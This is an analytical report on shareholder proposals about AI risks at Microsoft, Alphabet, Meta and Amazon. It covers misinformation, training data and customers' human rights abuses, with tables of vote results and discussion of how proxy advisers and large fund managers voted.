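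Wording affects individual results. Cavé and colleagues found that proposals to change the duties of board members were among the least popular in 2024, and thought most investors considered them too prescriptive. In 2025 Amazon's shareholders voted on a softer request for an outside review of how the board oversees AI's risks to human rights. It won 10.3%, according to PRI's *Human Rights Impact of AI Deployment at AMAZON.COM, INC*, slightly more than the proposed AI committee had won a year earlier, even though support for social proposals was falling. But poor drafting can't explain why Alphabet's advertising proposal lost support, since both versions asked for the same assessment.

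The average fell between 2025 and 2026 mainly because the mix of proposals changed, with the water request and the workers' council accounting for most of the fall. By contrast, average support for all shareholder proposals rose to 27.9% in 2026, according to *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026). A change in mix may also explain this rise, because governance proposals, such as those on voting rights, get much more support than social ones and made up a larger share of filings in 2026.

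### How the largest managers vote

At Amazon and Microsoft, a proposal has little chance of winning a majority without the index fund managers' support. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street supported an average of 7.5% of shareholder resolutions in 2025, according to Stewart, down from about 9% in each of the previous two years. The 40 US managers Stewart examined outside the ten largest supported 28.8%, and the eight European managers supported 46.7%.

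These percentages cover every subject, so they are only indirect evidence of how the three managers vote on AI. Their support for AI proposals was probably lower than 7.5%, because most of those proposals concern social or environmental issues, which the largest managers support less often than governance proposals. Raimonde (2026) reports in *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* that all three have pulled back from supporting climate measures.

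Suppose the three managers cast 20% of the votes at Amazon and all opposed the climate proposal. The 18.4% it won would then be 23% of everyone else's votes. If all three had supported it instead, it would have won 38.4%. The proposal would still have failed, but Amazon's board would have found the result much harder to dismiss. The same managers have far less influence at Alphabet, where BlackRock, the largest disclosed outside holder, has only 2.5% of the votes.

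These managers' votes are becoming harder to predict. Each manager has split its stewardship team, the staff who vote and talk to companies, according to Alliance Advisors, which advises companies on shareholder votes. Two teams at one manager could now vote differently on the same AI proposal. *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs, 2026) describes a wider breakdown of the voting blocs that companies used to rely on to forecast results.

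### What ISS and Glass Lewis recommend

Many institutions buy research from a proxy adviser before they vote, most often ISS or Glass Lewis. Glass Lewis supported 17 of the 20 AI proposals that reached a vote between January 2023 and June 2024, and ISS supported six of the seven for which Cavé and colleagues could find its recommendation. But both advisers opposed a request for a report on AI misinformation at Microsoft because they thought the company already disclosed enough. Norway's fund appears to have supported it, so large investors don't always follow the advisers. Glass Lewis also opposed the proposal for an AI committee on Amazon's board.

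Glass Lewis added a section on AI to its voting policy for 2025. According to Perkins Coie's *Glass Lewis Voting Policy Changes for 2025*, Glass Lewis expects companies that develop or use AI to disclose clearly how the board oversees it and how directors keep up with the technology. A company could meet this expectation with a good description of its committees and training. It wouldn't need to disclose the results of any safety test, because the policy covers the board's role.

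ISS had generally supported proposals on human rights, climate, diversity and political contributions, but for 2026 it began judging them case by case. Many AI proposals fall under human rights or climate. As Westcott argues, the change seems to have confirmed a shift that had already happened. ISS supported 43% of social and environmental proposals in 2024, 10% in 2025, before the new policy, and 13% in 2026.

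At Alphabet and Meta in 2026, ISS supported the training data proposals from the conservative National Legal and Policy Center. It opposed Alphabet proposals from other filers on data privacy, misinformation and board oversight of AI. The training data proposal received the most votes of the four at Alphabet. Across the market, social proposals averaged 34% when ISS supported them and 10% when it didn't, according to Cooley. The gap doesn't prove that ISS influenced the votes, because investors and ISS may have liked the same proposals.

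The advisers' influence is likely to weaken. From 2027 Glass Lewis will replace its single set of recommendations with four perspectives, according to JD Supra's *Glass Lewis Releases 2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines*: one aligned with management, one on governance fundamentals, one for active owners and one on sustainability. Glass Lewis could therefore support an AI proposal under one perspective and oppose it under another, and a filer could no longer simply tell other shareholders that Glass Lewis was in favour.

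Politicians and regulators are also pressing the advisers. Several states have passed laws requiring extra disclosure from proxy advisers, and most similar bills elsewhere would require a written financial analysis when an adviser opposes a board. Courts have blocked Texas, Indiana and Kansas from applying their laws to ISS and Glass Lewis. In August 2026 the US Justice Department raised "significant competition concerns" about the industry and signalled possible action against ISS, according to Law360's *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement*. The state measures make it less work for an adviser to side with the board than to oppose it, whatever the merits of an AI proposal.

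### Why a losing vote can still matter

A board may ignore even a majority vote, but a large minority can persuade it to settle. In 2024 the AFL-CIO's requests for reports on AI use won 37.5% of the vote at Apple and 43.3% at Netflix. The union federation withdrew similar proposals at Comcast and Disney after both companies promised to disclose more. Cavé and colleagues think it plausible that the companies were anticipating what shareholders wanted.

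Votes can also draw other investors' attention to a risk. Jill Fisch, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Raimonde that this could affect share prices. Kelly Poole of As You Sow said the exact percentage mattered less than the chance to signal concern and educate investors. Her group filed some of the climate proposals, so she has an interest in playing down low votes.

The signal is weaker when directors face no consequences for ignoring it. One of the seven proposals that Amazon kept off its 2026 ballot was on responsible AI. The SOC Investment Group, a coalition of union investors, responded to the exclusions by campaigning against three members and one former member of the board's nominating committee. ISS supported all four, and each won between 90% and 94% of the vote, according to Westcott.

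## Proposals on misinformation and training data

In December 2024, Microsoft's shareholders voted on two proposals asking for yearly reports on the risks of the company's AI. Arjuna Capital, an activist American investment firm, wanted a report on misinformation. The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative group, wanted one on the outside data used to train AI. The proposals had nearly the same wording, but NLPC's received almost twice as many votes. Both groups have also submitted their proposals at Meta and Alphabet, and the boards have opposed every version.

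### Arjuna's request for a report on misinformation

Arjuna first filed its request ahead of Microsoft's meeting of 7 December 2023, on behalf of Krist Novoselic, a shareholder and co-founder of the rock band Nirvana. Arjuna Capital's *Microsoft Investors Weigh in on Generative Artificial Intelligence’s Mis- and Disinformation Problem* lists the firm's partners, including the campaign group Ekō and Open MIC, a non-profit that organises shareholder campaigns at technology companies. An earlier proposal backed by Arjuna led Microsoft to publish a report on its handling of sexual harassment, according to GeekWire's *Nirvana's Krist Novoselic and other Microsoft shareholders press company on AI safety*, which reprints the 2023 proposal and the board's reply.

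The resolved clause called for Microsoft's board to report within a year on the risks that the company's role in AI-generated misinformation posed to its operations and finances, and to public welfare. The report would also cover any steps the company planned to take and their effectiveness. The board would update it annually.

In the supporting statement, the filers quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who feared "large-scale disinformation", and Microsoft's warning that its Bing search engine would sometimes misrepresent what it found. They argued that this public harm could also hurt Microsoft financially. A US law, Section 230, shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, but the filers said it might not protect Microsoft if Bing defamed someone, because a chatbot writes its own text.

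Arjuna Capital's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2023) gave shareholders more examples. Washington Post reporters had found that Bing's AI answered about 10% of their questions inadequately or inaccurately. A fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon had briefly moved the stock market, and people had used AI voices to phone in bomb threats to schools. Arjuna also made the universal owner's argument that damage to the wider economy hurts shareholders with diversified portfolios.

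This evidence was stronger about the risks of generative AI in general than about Microsoft. Arjuna didn't link the Pentagon image or the bomb threats to any Microsoft product, and the proposal referred to "Microsoft's ChatGPT", although OpenAI makes ChatGPT. The Post's test was more useful because it measured how often Microsoft's own product failed.

Arjuna and Open MIC filed similar proposals for Meta's and Alphabet's 2024 meetings, with more specific evidence against Alphabet. Arjuna (2024) told shareholders that Google's chatbot, Bard, had made a factual error in a launch demonstration, and that Alphabet had lost about $100 billion in market value as a result. In March 2023 two Google employees who reviewed AI products advised against releasing Bard, but Google released it that month. Arjuna also cited the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which got Bard to produce false narratives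 on 78% of the topics it tried. The researchers had asked Bard to play a role, so their result shows that people could get around its safeguards but doesn't measure how often ordinary users would see falsehoods.

In *A message to META investors* (2024), campaigners reported that Meta had approved AI-generated advertisements in India that broke its own stated policy.

The filers made the request easier to satisfy in the 2024 versions by changing one detail. They had asked Microsoft's board to report how effective its efforts were, but they asked Meta and Alphabet only to report how they would measure effectiveness. A company could comply by describing a method without publishing any results. But Julia Cedarholm, who worked on Arjuna's campaign, said investors were asking for "quantitative metrics", according to ESG Investor's *AI Proposals Ask Tech Giants to go “Beyond Platitudes”*.

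### How the boards replied and shareholders voted

Microsoft's board called the proposed report unnecessary. The board pointed to the company's reports under European and Australian codes on disinformation, a May 2023 paper on Bing, and a new annual AI governance report planned for release before June 2024. It also described the company's purchase of Miburo, a firm that detects foreign influence campaigns, and its work to protect political campaigns from hacking. Those efforts deal mostly with disinformation spread by others and would do little about false answers from Bing.

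The board responded more convincingly to the filers' complaint that Microsoft had eliminated its entire AI ethics and society team. It said that the team's final closure affected seven people, and that nearly 350 employees worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time.

Meta's and Alphabet's boards replied in more general terms, as quoted in *Generative AI is in the crosshairs at Meta and Alphabet annual meetings* (Goldman, 2024). Meta cited its "five pillars of Responsible AI" and its spending on safety and security. Alphabet said that its risk frameworks, policies and tools provided "a foundation" for dealing with AI misinformation, and that it tested models before launch and reported publicly on its work. Goldman also reported that Google was being ridiculed in the week before Meta's meeting because its new AI search had told people to put glue on pizza.

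The misinformation proposal won 21.2% of the vote at Microsoft, according to PRI's *AI impact on misinformation and disinformation at Microsoft Corporation*. It won 16.7% at Meta on 29 May 2024 and 17.6% at Alphabet on 7 June. Open MIC puts support among outside shareholders at 53.6% at Meta and 45.7% at Alphabet, so the proposal would have passed at Meta if the founder's votes had been excluded.

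ISS had found Microsoft's disclosure sufficient, but it supported the proposals at Meta and Alphabet. Its recommendations suggest that Microsoft had the best case that another report was unnecessary.

Arjuna, Open MIC and Ekō refiled their proposal at Microsoft in July 2024. Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2024) shows that support fell by about an eighth, to 18.7%, that December. Average support for social and environmental proposals fell slightly more, by about a fifth, between 2023 and 2024.

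The request was not on Microsoft's ballot in 2025. Microsoft couldn't have excluded it for low support, since the proposal had cleared the 15% threshold that applies after two votes. The filers may have decided that a third vote wasn't worth the effort, because the proposal would have needed 25% support in that vote to return.

A related proposal at Alphabet in 2026 asked for an outside assessment instead of a report by the board, and won 9.3%, down from 17.6%. ISS opposed it this time. The new request and the loss of ISS's support could each explain part of the fall.

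### NLPC's request for a report on training data

NLPC began its campaign at Microsoft in 2024. It asked for an annual report on the risks to the company's operations and finances, and to public welfare, from "unethical or improper usage of external data" in developing and training AI. It also asked Microsoft to describe how it reduces those risks and measures whether its efforts work.

An AI developer might run such risks by copying news articles without permission, collecting people's personal information from websites, or training on confidential documents that customers uploaded. PRI's *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight at Microsoft Corporation* gives the evidence NLPC presented to shareholders in 2025. NLPC cited a claim that OpenAI had taken private conversations and medical data from the web, and a copyright lawsuit by the New York Times against OpenAI and Microsoft. It also objected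 to Recall, a Windows feature that takes screenshots of users' activity, and to a former director of the National Security Agency serving on OpenAI's board.

The lawsuits are the strongest part of this evidence because they could cost Microsoft money regardless of which company collected the data. But they were still allegations, and NLPC didn't show that Microsoft had used Recall's screenshots for training. Having a former intelligence chief on OpenAI's board is a reason to ask about surveillance, but it isn't evidence that anyone misused data.

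The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC) shows its politics more clearly in its longer appeals to shareholders. In 2024, it warned that the US government was trying to control AI in order to control speech, and that the government might use Microsoft's federal contracts to win concessions from the company. It also argued that Microsoft could win customers by being the first large AI company to become known for privacy.

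At Meta, NLPC based its case on the company's history with personal data, including a European privacy fine of €1.2 billion. In *NLPC Challenges Meta on Data Privacy at Annual Meeting* (2025), it described the report it wanted as a "concise audit" covering the risks of improper data sourcing, the controls in place and how their effectiveness is measured.

| Meeting | Subject of the report or assessment | Support |
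|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Misinformation | 21.2% |
| Meta, May 2024 | Misinformation | 16.7% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Misinformation | 17.6% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Misinformation | 18.7% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Training data | 36.2% |
| Meta, May 2025 | Training data | 9.9% |
| Alphabet, June 2025 | Training data | 12.4% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Training data | 13.4% |
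| Meta, May 2026 | Training data | 10.2% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Misinformation (outside assessment) | 9.3% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Training data | 12.3% |

Support for NLPC's request held steady at Meta and Alphabet but fell by almost two thirds in one year at Microsoft. A general turn against shareholder proposals can't explain that drop, because two other proposals on Microsoft's ballot in both years lost much less of their support. Support fell by 14% for the proposal on data centres in countries with human rights concerns and by 10% for the one on AI for oil and gas.

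Support for the request fell by about 1.1 billion votes, according to Microsoft's published counts. That is far more than Vanguard's entire stake of about 665 million shares at the end of 2023, so several large investors, or a great many smaller ones, must have changed their votes. Microsoft's lobbying may have contributed to the drop. In the *2025 Proxy Statement*, its board said the company had approached investors holding over 35% of its shares to discuss its practices and the laws on training AI. The board was describing the year to June 2025, so some of those conversations may have taken place before the 2024 vote.

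In 2024, Microsoft's board argued that OpenAI was a separate organisation responsible for its own data. NLPC thought the high vote that year showed that shareholders "saw through this argument", but the board used the same argument in 2025, when support fell to 13.4%.

That result was below the 15% threshold, so Microsoft can keep the subject off its ballot until 2029. For the 2026 meeting, NLPC instead filed a proposal on shareholders' rights, according to Mr. CorpGov.

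### Opposed politics, almost the same request

Arjuna and NLPC ask for the same kind of document, although Arjuna worries that technology companies do too little about falsehoods and NLPC worries that governments will use efforts to counter falsehoods to control what people can say.

| Part of the request | Arjuna and Open MIC | NLPC |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | Misinformation that the company helps to create or spread with AI | Unethical or improper use of outside data in AI |
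| What is at risk | The company's operations and finances, and public welfare | The same |
| Response | Steps the company plans to take | Steps the company takes |
| Effectiveness | The effectiveness of those steps, or how the company will measure it | How the company measures it |
| Timing | Within a year, then annually | The same |

NLPC probably adapted Arjuna's text, which had appeared on Microsoft's ballot a year earlier. The format suits filers of any politics. A request for a report avoids the ban on micromanagement, and the mention of finances gives even investors who don't share the filer's views a reason to vote for it.

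The words "public welfare" extend both requests beyond the company's own losses. Microsoft would have to consider harm to a voter misled by Bing, or to a novelist whose pirated book ended up in a training set, even if neither could sue. Each request covers only harm from the source it names, so a report on misinformation would not have to discuss training data or any other danger from the same model.

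Shareholders seem to have judged NLPC's request separately from its politics. In 2025 NLPC also recommended two proposals about Microsoft and censorship, one of them on generative AI. Each won less than 1%, while NLPC's own training data request won 13.4% at the same meeting. Anima, an Italian asset manager, supported NLPC's request at Meta for reasons that a left-leaning campaign could also have given. According to PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta*, Anima's reasons were that Meta itself treats data privacy as a human rights priority and that regulators were paying more attention to it.

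Microsoft's December 2024 meeting offers the cleanest comparison because the same shareholders voted on both proposals on the same day. The proposals had the same format, so the gap in support must come mainly from the subject, the sponsor or what Microsoft already disclosed. The sponsor is an unlikely explanation, given how badly the censorship proposals did a year later. The subject probably mattered more, because the New York Times was already suing Microsoft over training data, whereas the filers' legal argument about misinformation depended on how courts would read Section 230. Microsoft had also been reporting on disinformation for longer than on its data sources.

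If the companies published reports on both misinformation and training data, Arjuna and NLPC would probably disagree about what they meant. If Alphabet announced that it had removed a million AI-generated falsehoods from YouTube, for example, Arjuna might welcome the figure as a sign that the company's controls worked, while NLPC might cite it as proof of censorship. They would disagree less about a report on training data, because people on both sides object when a company takes private information without asking.

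### Whether the existing reports were enough

Each filer asked the company to assess the risk, describe its response, and provide some way to judge whether the response worked. The boards' reports mostly described the companies' responses.

Microsoft's defence relied partly on an annual transparency report that did not yet exist when shareholders voted in December 2023. The most relevant document already available was the company's September 2023 report under the European code, which the board said specifically covered generative AI. Arjuna dismissed the European and Australian reports as outlines of Microsoft's commitments. That was probably too harsh on the European report, since the code asks companies for figures as well as descriptions. But the board's reply to shareholders gave no error rate for Bing and no measure of whether its safeguards reduced false answers.

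Microsoft published its first Responsible AI Transparency Report in May 2024. Open MIC acknowledged that the report made the company more open about how it develops and releases generative AI, but refiled its proposal because it thought the report still didn't adequately assess the risks of misinformation or the effectiveness of Microsoft's response. Most shareholders didn't support the request either before or after the report came out. Support fell by only 2.5 percentage points, so the report doesn't seem to have changed many supporters' minds.

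Alphabet had published a 2023 update on its AI principles, covering the principles themselves, governance and methods for reducing risk. Arjuna objected that shareholders had to trust that the company was applying them well. Events in February 2024 supported that objection. Google's Gemini model produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis, and chief executive Sundar Pichai called the model's responses "completely unacceptable". Alphabet told shareholders that it tested models before launch, but they couldn't learn from a list of tests why this problem had got through.

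Meta's defence was the weakest of the three. Its board cited principles, spending and tools, but its regular reports on enforcing its content rules didn't measure misinformation specifically. The five pillars didn't show how many deceptive AI advertisements Meta had approved in India.

Microsoft gave a fuller answer on training data. By the 2025 vote, its model cards (fact sheets about individual AI models) and other public documents described five kinds of data: public web pages, material licensed from publishers, data from some of its consumer services, synthetic data and human feedback. The board said Microsoft didn't train on paywalled pages or websites that had opted out. Investors could check those statements against evidence from a lawsuit or technical investigation, which is hard to do with a promise to be responsible.

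But the board again relied partly on future documents. It said Microsoft "will complete" a European Union template on training data for specific models, and that a California law would require similar reporting from January 2026, a month after the vote. These disclosures describe what goes into a model, but NLPC also wanted to know what could go wrong and how Microsoft would check whether its precautions worked. NLPC complained that Microsoft published no measure of success, and the board's reply didn't mention one. For OpenAI's models, the board referred shareholders to a blog post by OpenAI.

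The Post's reporters managed a rough test of Bing with a list of questions. Microsoft could have run a much larger test every year and published the trend, despite the reasonable objections that there is no agreed measure of misinformation and that a bad figure would make headlines even if its rivals were worse. Training data is harder to report on because of the lawsuits. A frank assessment of improper use could help the New York Times in court. NLPC's resolved clause lets the company omit legally privileged information, so Microsoft could have published the report NLPC asked for without its lawyers' view of the biggest risk.

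## Proposals on how governments, armies and advertisers use the companies' AI

Shareholders have asked Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon to report on the harm customers can cause with products that work as intended. For example, an army might store intercepted phone calls on rented servers, or an employer might pay for a job advertisement that an algorithm shows mostly to men. Investors have a harder case to make about this kind of harm than about a failure of the company's own product, such as a false answer from Microsoft's Bing. Two of these requests received the most votes of any shareholder proposals at Microsoft's 2025 meeting.

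In each case, the filers want the company to trace how a customer's use of its products harms identifiable people. In the best-documented case, the customer is Unit 8200 of Israeli military intelligence, which used Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The people affected are Palestinians whose phone calls the unit allegedly recorded.

The evidence is weakest for the most serious claims. Microsoft knows what it sold and to whom, and it has found evidence for parts of a news report about what the unit did with it. But the claims that the military used the recordings to choose bombing targets in Gaza and to blackmail people in the West Bank come from sources inside the unit, according to Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*. The letter also repeats an allegation that Microsoft helped move the data from Europe to Israel. If that is true, Microsoft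 may have contributed to the harm under the UN Guiding Principles, and would have greater responsibilities than a company that had only rented out storage.

| Meeting | Subject of the request | Customers | People at risk | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, May 2024 | Customers' use of certain technologies | Police and other agencies | People wrongly identified or tracked | 19.1% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | AI-driven advertising | Advertisers | Users profiled or excluded | 18.6% |
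| Alphabet, June 2025 | AI-driven advertising | Advertisers | Users profiled or excluded | 14.3% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Data centres in countries with human rights concerns | Companies and public bodies there | People whose data a government demands | 27.5% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Human rights due diligence | Armies, police and others | Palestinians, Uyghurs | 26.3% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Government use of cloud and AI | Armies, immigration agencies | People under surveillance | Below 12.3% |
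| Microsoft, December 2026 | Human rights due diligence | Armies, immigration agencies | Palestinians, immigrants in the US | Vote due 8 December |

### Microsoft's checks on its military customers

On 1 July 2025, 59 shareholders filed a proposal asking Microsoft's board to report on whether the company's human rights due diligence works, according to their briefing, *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*. The lead filer was the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, the order of Catholic sisters that also leads this year's proposal. The proposal's resolved clause, reprinted in PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*, covers how well Microsoft prevents, identifies and addresses "customer misuse" of its AI and cloud services that violates human rights or the laws of war.

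Most of the filers' evidence concerned Israel. Press reports had alleged that the Israeli military used Microsoft's AI and cloud services in its attacks on Palestinians. In May 2025, after an internal review and another by an outside firm, Microsoft said it had found no evidence of anyone using its technologies "to target or harm people" in Gaza. The filers objected that the company hadn't defined harm, named the firm or described the reviews. They also cited Chinese start-ups that had gone through a Microsoft support programme and later worked with the police in Xinjiang, where the government represses the Uyghur population.

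On 6 August, five weeks after the filing, The Guardian published a much stronger example. It reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' calls. Microsoft hired Covington & Burling, the law firm behind the earlier outside review, to investigate. This time the firm found evidence supporting parts of the report, and in September Microsoft stopped providing some services to the military.

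The first finding concerned targeting and harm and the second concerned surveillance, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But Microsoft and the same law firm had examined the same customer only months earlier without reporting the surveillance. That supports the filers' claim that the company's checks could miss serious misuse.

The board still considered the report unnecessary, replying that Microsoft was "already doing what the proposal seeks". It described regular impact assessments, contracts that forbid abuse, and outside assessments through the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, investors, academics and human rights groups. The board also cited its response to The Guardian's report and promised to publish Covington's recommendations. It said the start-up programme offered only 180 days of training and credits, that Microsoft had no influence over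 what companies did years later, and that the Chinese companies in question were no longer customers.

The reply about the start-ups is reasonable, since few companies could answer for everyone they once trained. The outside assessments are a weaker defence because they cover freedom of expression and privacy, so an assessor could approve of how Microsoft handles censorship demands without examining how an army uses its cloud. The board also relied on a human rights report that it planned to publish in December 2025, the month of the vote. Microsoft's *Additional Proxy Materials (DEFA14A)* (2025), filed a month before the meeting, also cites further due diligence steps and a new portal for staff to report concerns.

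Shareholders rejected the proposal on 5 December 2025, but it won 26.3% of the vote. Glass Lewis had recommended voting against it, according to the ADL (Anti-Defamation League), an American group that fights antisemitism. The ADL and JLens, an investment adviser that promotes Jewish values, campaigned against the proposal because they thought its purpose was to target Israel. The resolved clause doesn't name a country, so the requested report would have covered every customer, but most of the supporting statement was about Israel.

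### The same request in 2026

The filers have submitted a nearly identical resolved clause for Microsoft's meeting on 8 December 2026, and shareholders had not voted on it as of 5 December. The filers' combined holding has grown to more than $300 million, and their supporting statement is more confident. In 2025 they wrote that Microsoft's due diligence "may be ineffective", but the new text, published by the Catholic social justice group IPJC (2026), drops "may be".

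Microsoft said its investigation found evidence that "supported elements" of The Guardian's reporting. The filers overstate this when they write that Microsoft confirmed in June 2026 that its cloud was storing mass surveillance data on Palestinians. Microsoft had already announced its main findings in September 2025.

The filers also cite evidence unrelated to Israel, including reports that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses Microsoft's cloud in its crackdown on immigrants. They object to Microsoft's partnership with Palantir too, whose software they link to abuses in immigration enforcement. ICE tripled its reliance on Microsoft's cloud in the second half of 2025, according to reports cited by Investor Advocates for Social Justice. Microsoft says it does not believe ICE uses the cloud for mass surveillance, but some of its employees have filed internal ethics reports about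 this. These examples suggest a wider problem, but the evidence for them is weaker than for Unit 8200, where Microsoft itself found a breach of its terms.

Microsoft's June 2026 summary of its investigation partly answers the request. Investor Advocates for Social Justice complains that the summary doesn't explain the methods or specific findings, say whether the military used the data to choose targets, or offer any remedy to the people harmed. The complaint about methods is slightly overstated, since Microsoft does describe what kind of data the investigators used. But the summary doesn't estimate how often Microsoft's checks catch misuse, or separate Covington's recommendations, which the board had promised to publish, from the company's own ideas.

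The financial case for the proposal is also stronger than it was a year ago. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties filed a complaint against Microsoft under European data protection law over the Palestinian data, some of which was allegedly stored in the Netherlands. The complaint could lead a regulator to fine the company.

Support may still fall from 26%. ISS and Glass Lewis both recommend voting against two "Israel-related" human rights proposals at the meeting, according to an ADL and JLens release carried by Targeted News Service, and this is almost certainly one of them. Social proposals usually do much worse without ISS's support, so another 26% would be remarkable. If 2025 counts as the first vote on the subject, the proposal needs 15% this time to remain eligible for resubmission.

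The filers have an encouraging precedent at Palantir, where 56% of non-insider investors voted for a human rights impact assessment, according to Sister Susan Francois, whose congregation co-filed the Microsoft proposal. But Palantir's business is much more closely tied to armies and police than Microsoft's, so its shareholders may see human rights risks as more central to the company.

### Data centres in countries with human rights concerns

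A related proposal at Microsoft's 2025 meeting won slightly more support, with 27.5% of the vote. It asked Microsoft to report on how it assesses human rights risks before placing data centres in countries such as Saudi Arabia. The danger is that a government could legally demand a dissident's emails from a data centre on its territory, even if every customer obeyed Microsoft's terms.

Microsoft's board acknowledged that the company must comply with local law, but said it checks whether each government demand is valid and consistent with international norms. For Saudi Arabia, the company commissioned an independent assessment and decided that it could operate there responsibly. It can also refuse to offer facial recognition in a country, turn away riskier customers, or store data elsewhere. The board didn't say which of these substantial precautions it had chosen for Saudi Arabia, so investors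 had to trust its judgement.

### Alphabet's government customers

At Alphabet's 2026 meeting, a coalition led by Zevin Asset Management asked for a report on how gaps in the company's oversight could lead to its products "facilitating surveillance, censorship, profiling, and targeting" by governments that overreach. The coalition also wanted recommendations for reducing the risk. According to Nolan, the investors behind the proposal manage $1.15 trillion and directly hold about $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares. Those shares are about 0.05% of the company.

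The investors had sent the board a public letter on 20 April. Nolan also describes what appears to be a second letter, in which they asked for a meeting after Alphabet opposed the proposal. Marcela Pinilla of Zevin said they wanted to know whether Google could see how a government was using its technology, and whether it would intervene if it found misuse.

The proposal cites Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, as a possible conflict with Alphabet's principles on data. In ImpactAlpha's *Google's business is now dependent on AI* (2026), Pinilla and Lydia Kuykendal of Mercy Investment Services add the examples of ICE, the US military's Project Maven and Alphabet's expansion in Saudi Arabia.

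Some of their other evidence is less relevant. They mention a €50 million French privacy fine and a jury award of about $426 million. Both concerned how Google treated its own users' data, so they show that privacy failures can be expensive but provide little evidence about what Google's government customers do. Threats by Iran's Revolutionary Guard against Alphabet's sites in the Middle East are more relevant, because the company's work for governments could make it a target.

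Investors were also worried when Google dropped several pledges from its AI principles in February 2025. Google had pledged not to pursue technologies likely to cause overall harm, including weapons and some surveillance tools. It replaced these pledges with a general commitment to responsible development, including human oversight, due diligence and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Pinilla and Kuykendal argue that investors no longer have an objective way to judge when Google will refuse a contract.

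They are mostly right that investors lost something when Google changed its wording. Investors could once ask whether a product was a weapon and expect a yes or no, but now Google can answer that it weighed the risks. Still, the old pledges were never a strong check on contracts like Nimbus. Google already had that contract while the pledges were in force, and in 2024 it fired some employees who protested against it. The weapons pledge covered technologies whose main purpose was to cause harm, so Google could sell an army an ordinary cloud service and still claim to be keeping the pledge.

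Alphabet's board opposed the proposal, citing its "robust, multi-layered framework for data privacy and security" and saying its existing disclosures were transparent enough. That doesn't answer Pinilla's question, because a framework can keep hackers out of a government's files without revealing what the government does with them. The ADL and JLens again objected that the filers were singling out Israel. Kamil Zabielski of Storebrand, which backed the request, said the real issue was whether Alphabet's safeguards matched the risks, especially in conflicts.

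The proposal failed on 5 June 2026, with the founders holding most of the votes. Backing from Norway's fund brought it publicity, but it won less than the 12.3% that the training data proposal received at the same meeting. Fewer than a third of outside votes therefore supported it.

### Alphabet's advertisers

Alphabet's shareholders have also voted more than once on a proposal for an independent assessment of how Google's AI-driven targeted advertising affects human rights. In the 2025 text, given in PRI's *Report on Human Rights Impact of AI Driven Advertising Practices at Alphabet*, the filers note that advertising brought in more than 75% of Alphabet's revenue in 2023 and that the company announced over 30 new advertising features and products in a single quarter. They couldn't tell what human rights checks, if any, Google had carried out on them.

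The filers argue that targeting can invade people's privacy and make discrimination worse. For instance, a landlord might place a housing advertisement without excluding anyone, but an algorithm that has learned who usually clicks on such advertisements might rarely show it to members of an ethnic minority. The people who didn't see the advertisement would probably never know they had been harmed, and the landlord might not know who had missed it.

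Google's own system decides who sees each advertisement, so Google is closer to the harm than Microsoft is when an army rents Microsoft's servers. Under the UN Guiding Principles, Google could be causing or contributing to the harm. In 2019 Google published a summary of an outside human rights assessment of a tool for recognising celebrities' faces, so the filers could argue that an advertising system affecting billions of people deserved at least as much scrutiny.

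Their evidence of actual harm was weaker. They complained that Google's 2023 report on advertising safety didn't show which of its platforms carried the bad advertisements or whether those advertisements had hurt anyone. That omission is a reason to ask for an assessment, but it doesn't establish that Google's targeting discriminates. Anima, the Italian asset manager, supported the request because an assessment would help shareholders judge how well Alphabet manages the risk.

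The proposal won 14.3% of the vote in 2025. If the founders cast the same share of the votes as in 2026, about 37% of outside shareholders' votes were in favour. That would be a higher share of outside votes than any AI request at Alphabet received in 2026.

### Amazon's customers and facial recognition

Amazon's shareholders voted on customers' use of its technology before the disputes over Gaza reached Microsoft's ballot. In 2023 they considered requests for two reports, one on how the company checks its customers and one on its facial recognition technology. Police using such software could match a blurred picture from a shop camera to the wrong person and arrest them. The filers wanted Amazon to take some responsibility for finding out whether that happens.

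Both proposals had been resubmitted from the year before and received slightly less support, according to Open MIC's *Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2023), although the one on customer checks was still among the most successful at the meeting. Open MIC supported both and co-filed a new proposal for Amazon to disclose more about governments' requests to censor content. The new proposal won nearly 13% of the independent vote. Amazon didn't contact Open MIC to discuss any of these proposals.

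Open MIC suspected that technology companies were instead lobbying sympathetic investors to abstain, because it had noticed unusually high numbers of abstentions on a few proposals. It had no direct evidence, but Microsoft's 2025 results show a similar pattern, with about 108 million abstentions on the due diligence proposal compared with 64 million on the one about data centres. Some investors may have abstained to avoid taking sides over Gaza. Even if all the abstainers had voted in favour, support for the due diligence proposal would have risen by less than two percentage points.

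The 2024 request about customers' use of "certain technologies" was apparently the facial recognition proposal under a vaguer title. In 2025, investors asked Amazon about AI and human rights in broader terms. Among the proposals that shareholders rejected that year, GeekWire mentions one for stronger board oversight of AI's risks to human rights, but none about customer checks or facial recognition. Amazon could satisfy the oversight request by having an outsider review its board's procedures, without finding out which police forces use its products.

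### What a cloud company can see

A cloud company can object that it doesn't know what its customers do. Microsoft came closest to that objection in May 2025, when it said it had no "visibility into how customers use our software on their own servers or other devices". The filers quoted the remark in both years as an admission of a gap in the company's checks. However, the remark was about software on customers' own equipment, not about Azure, which runs on Microsoft's. The board didn't raise the objection in its 2025 reply.

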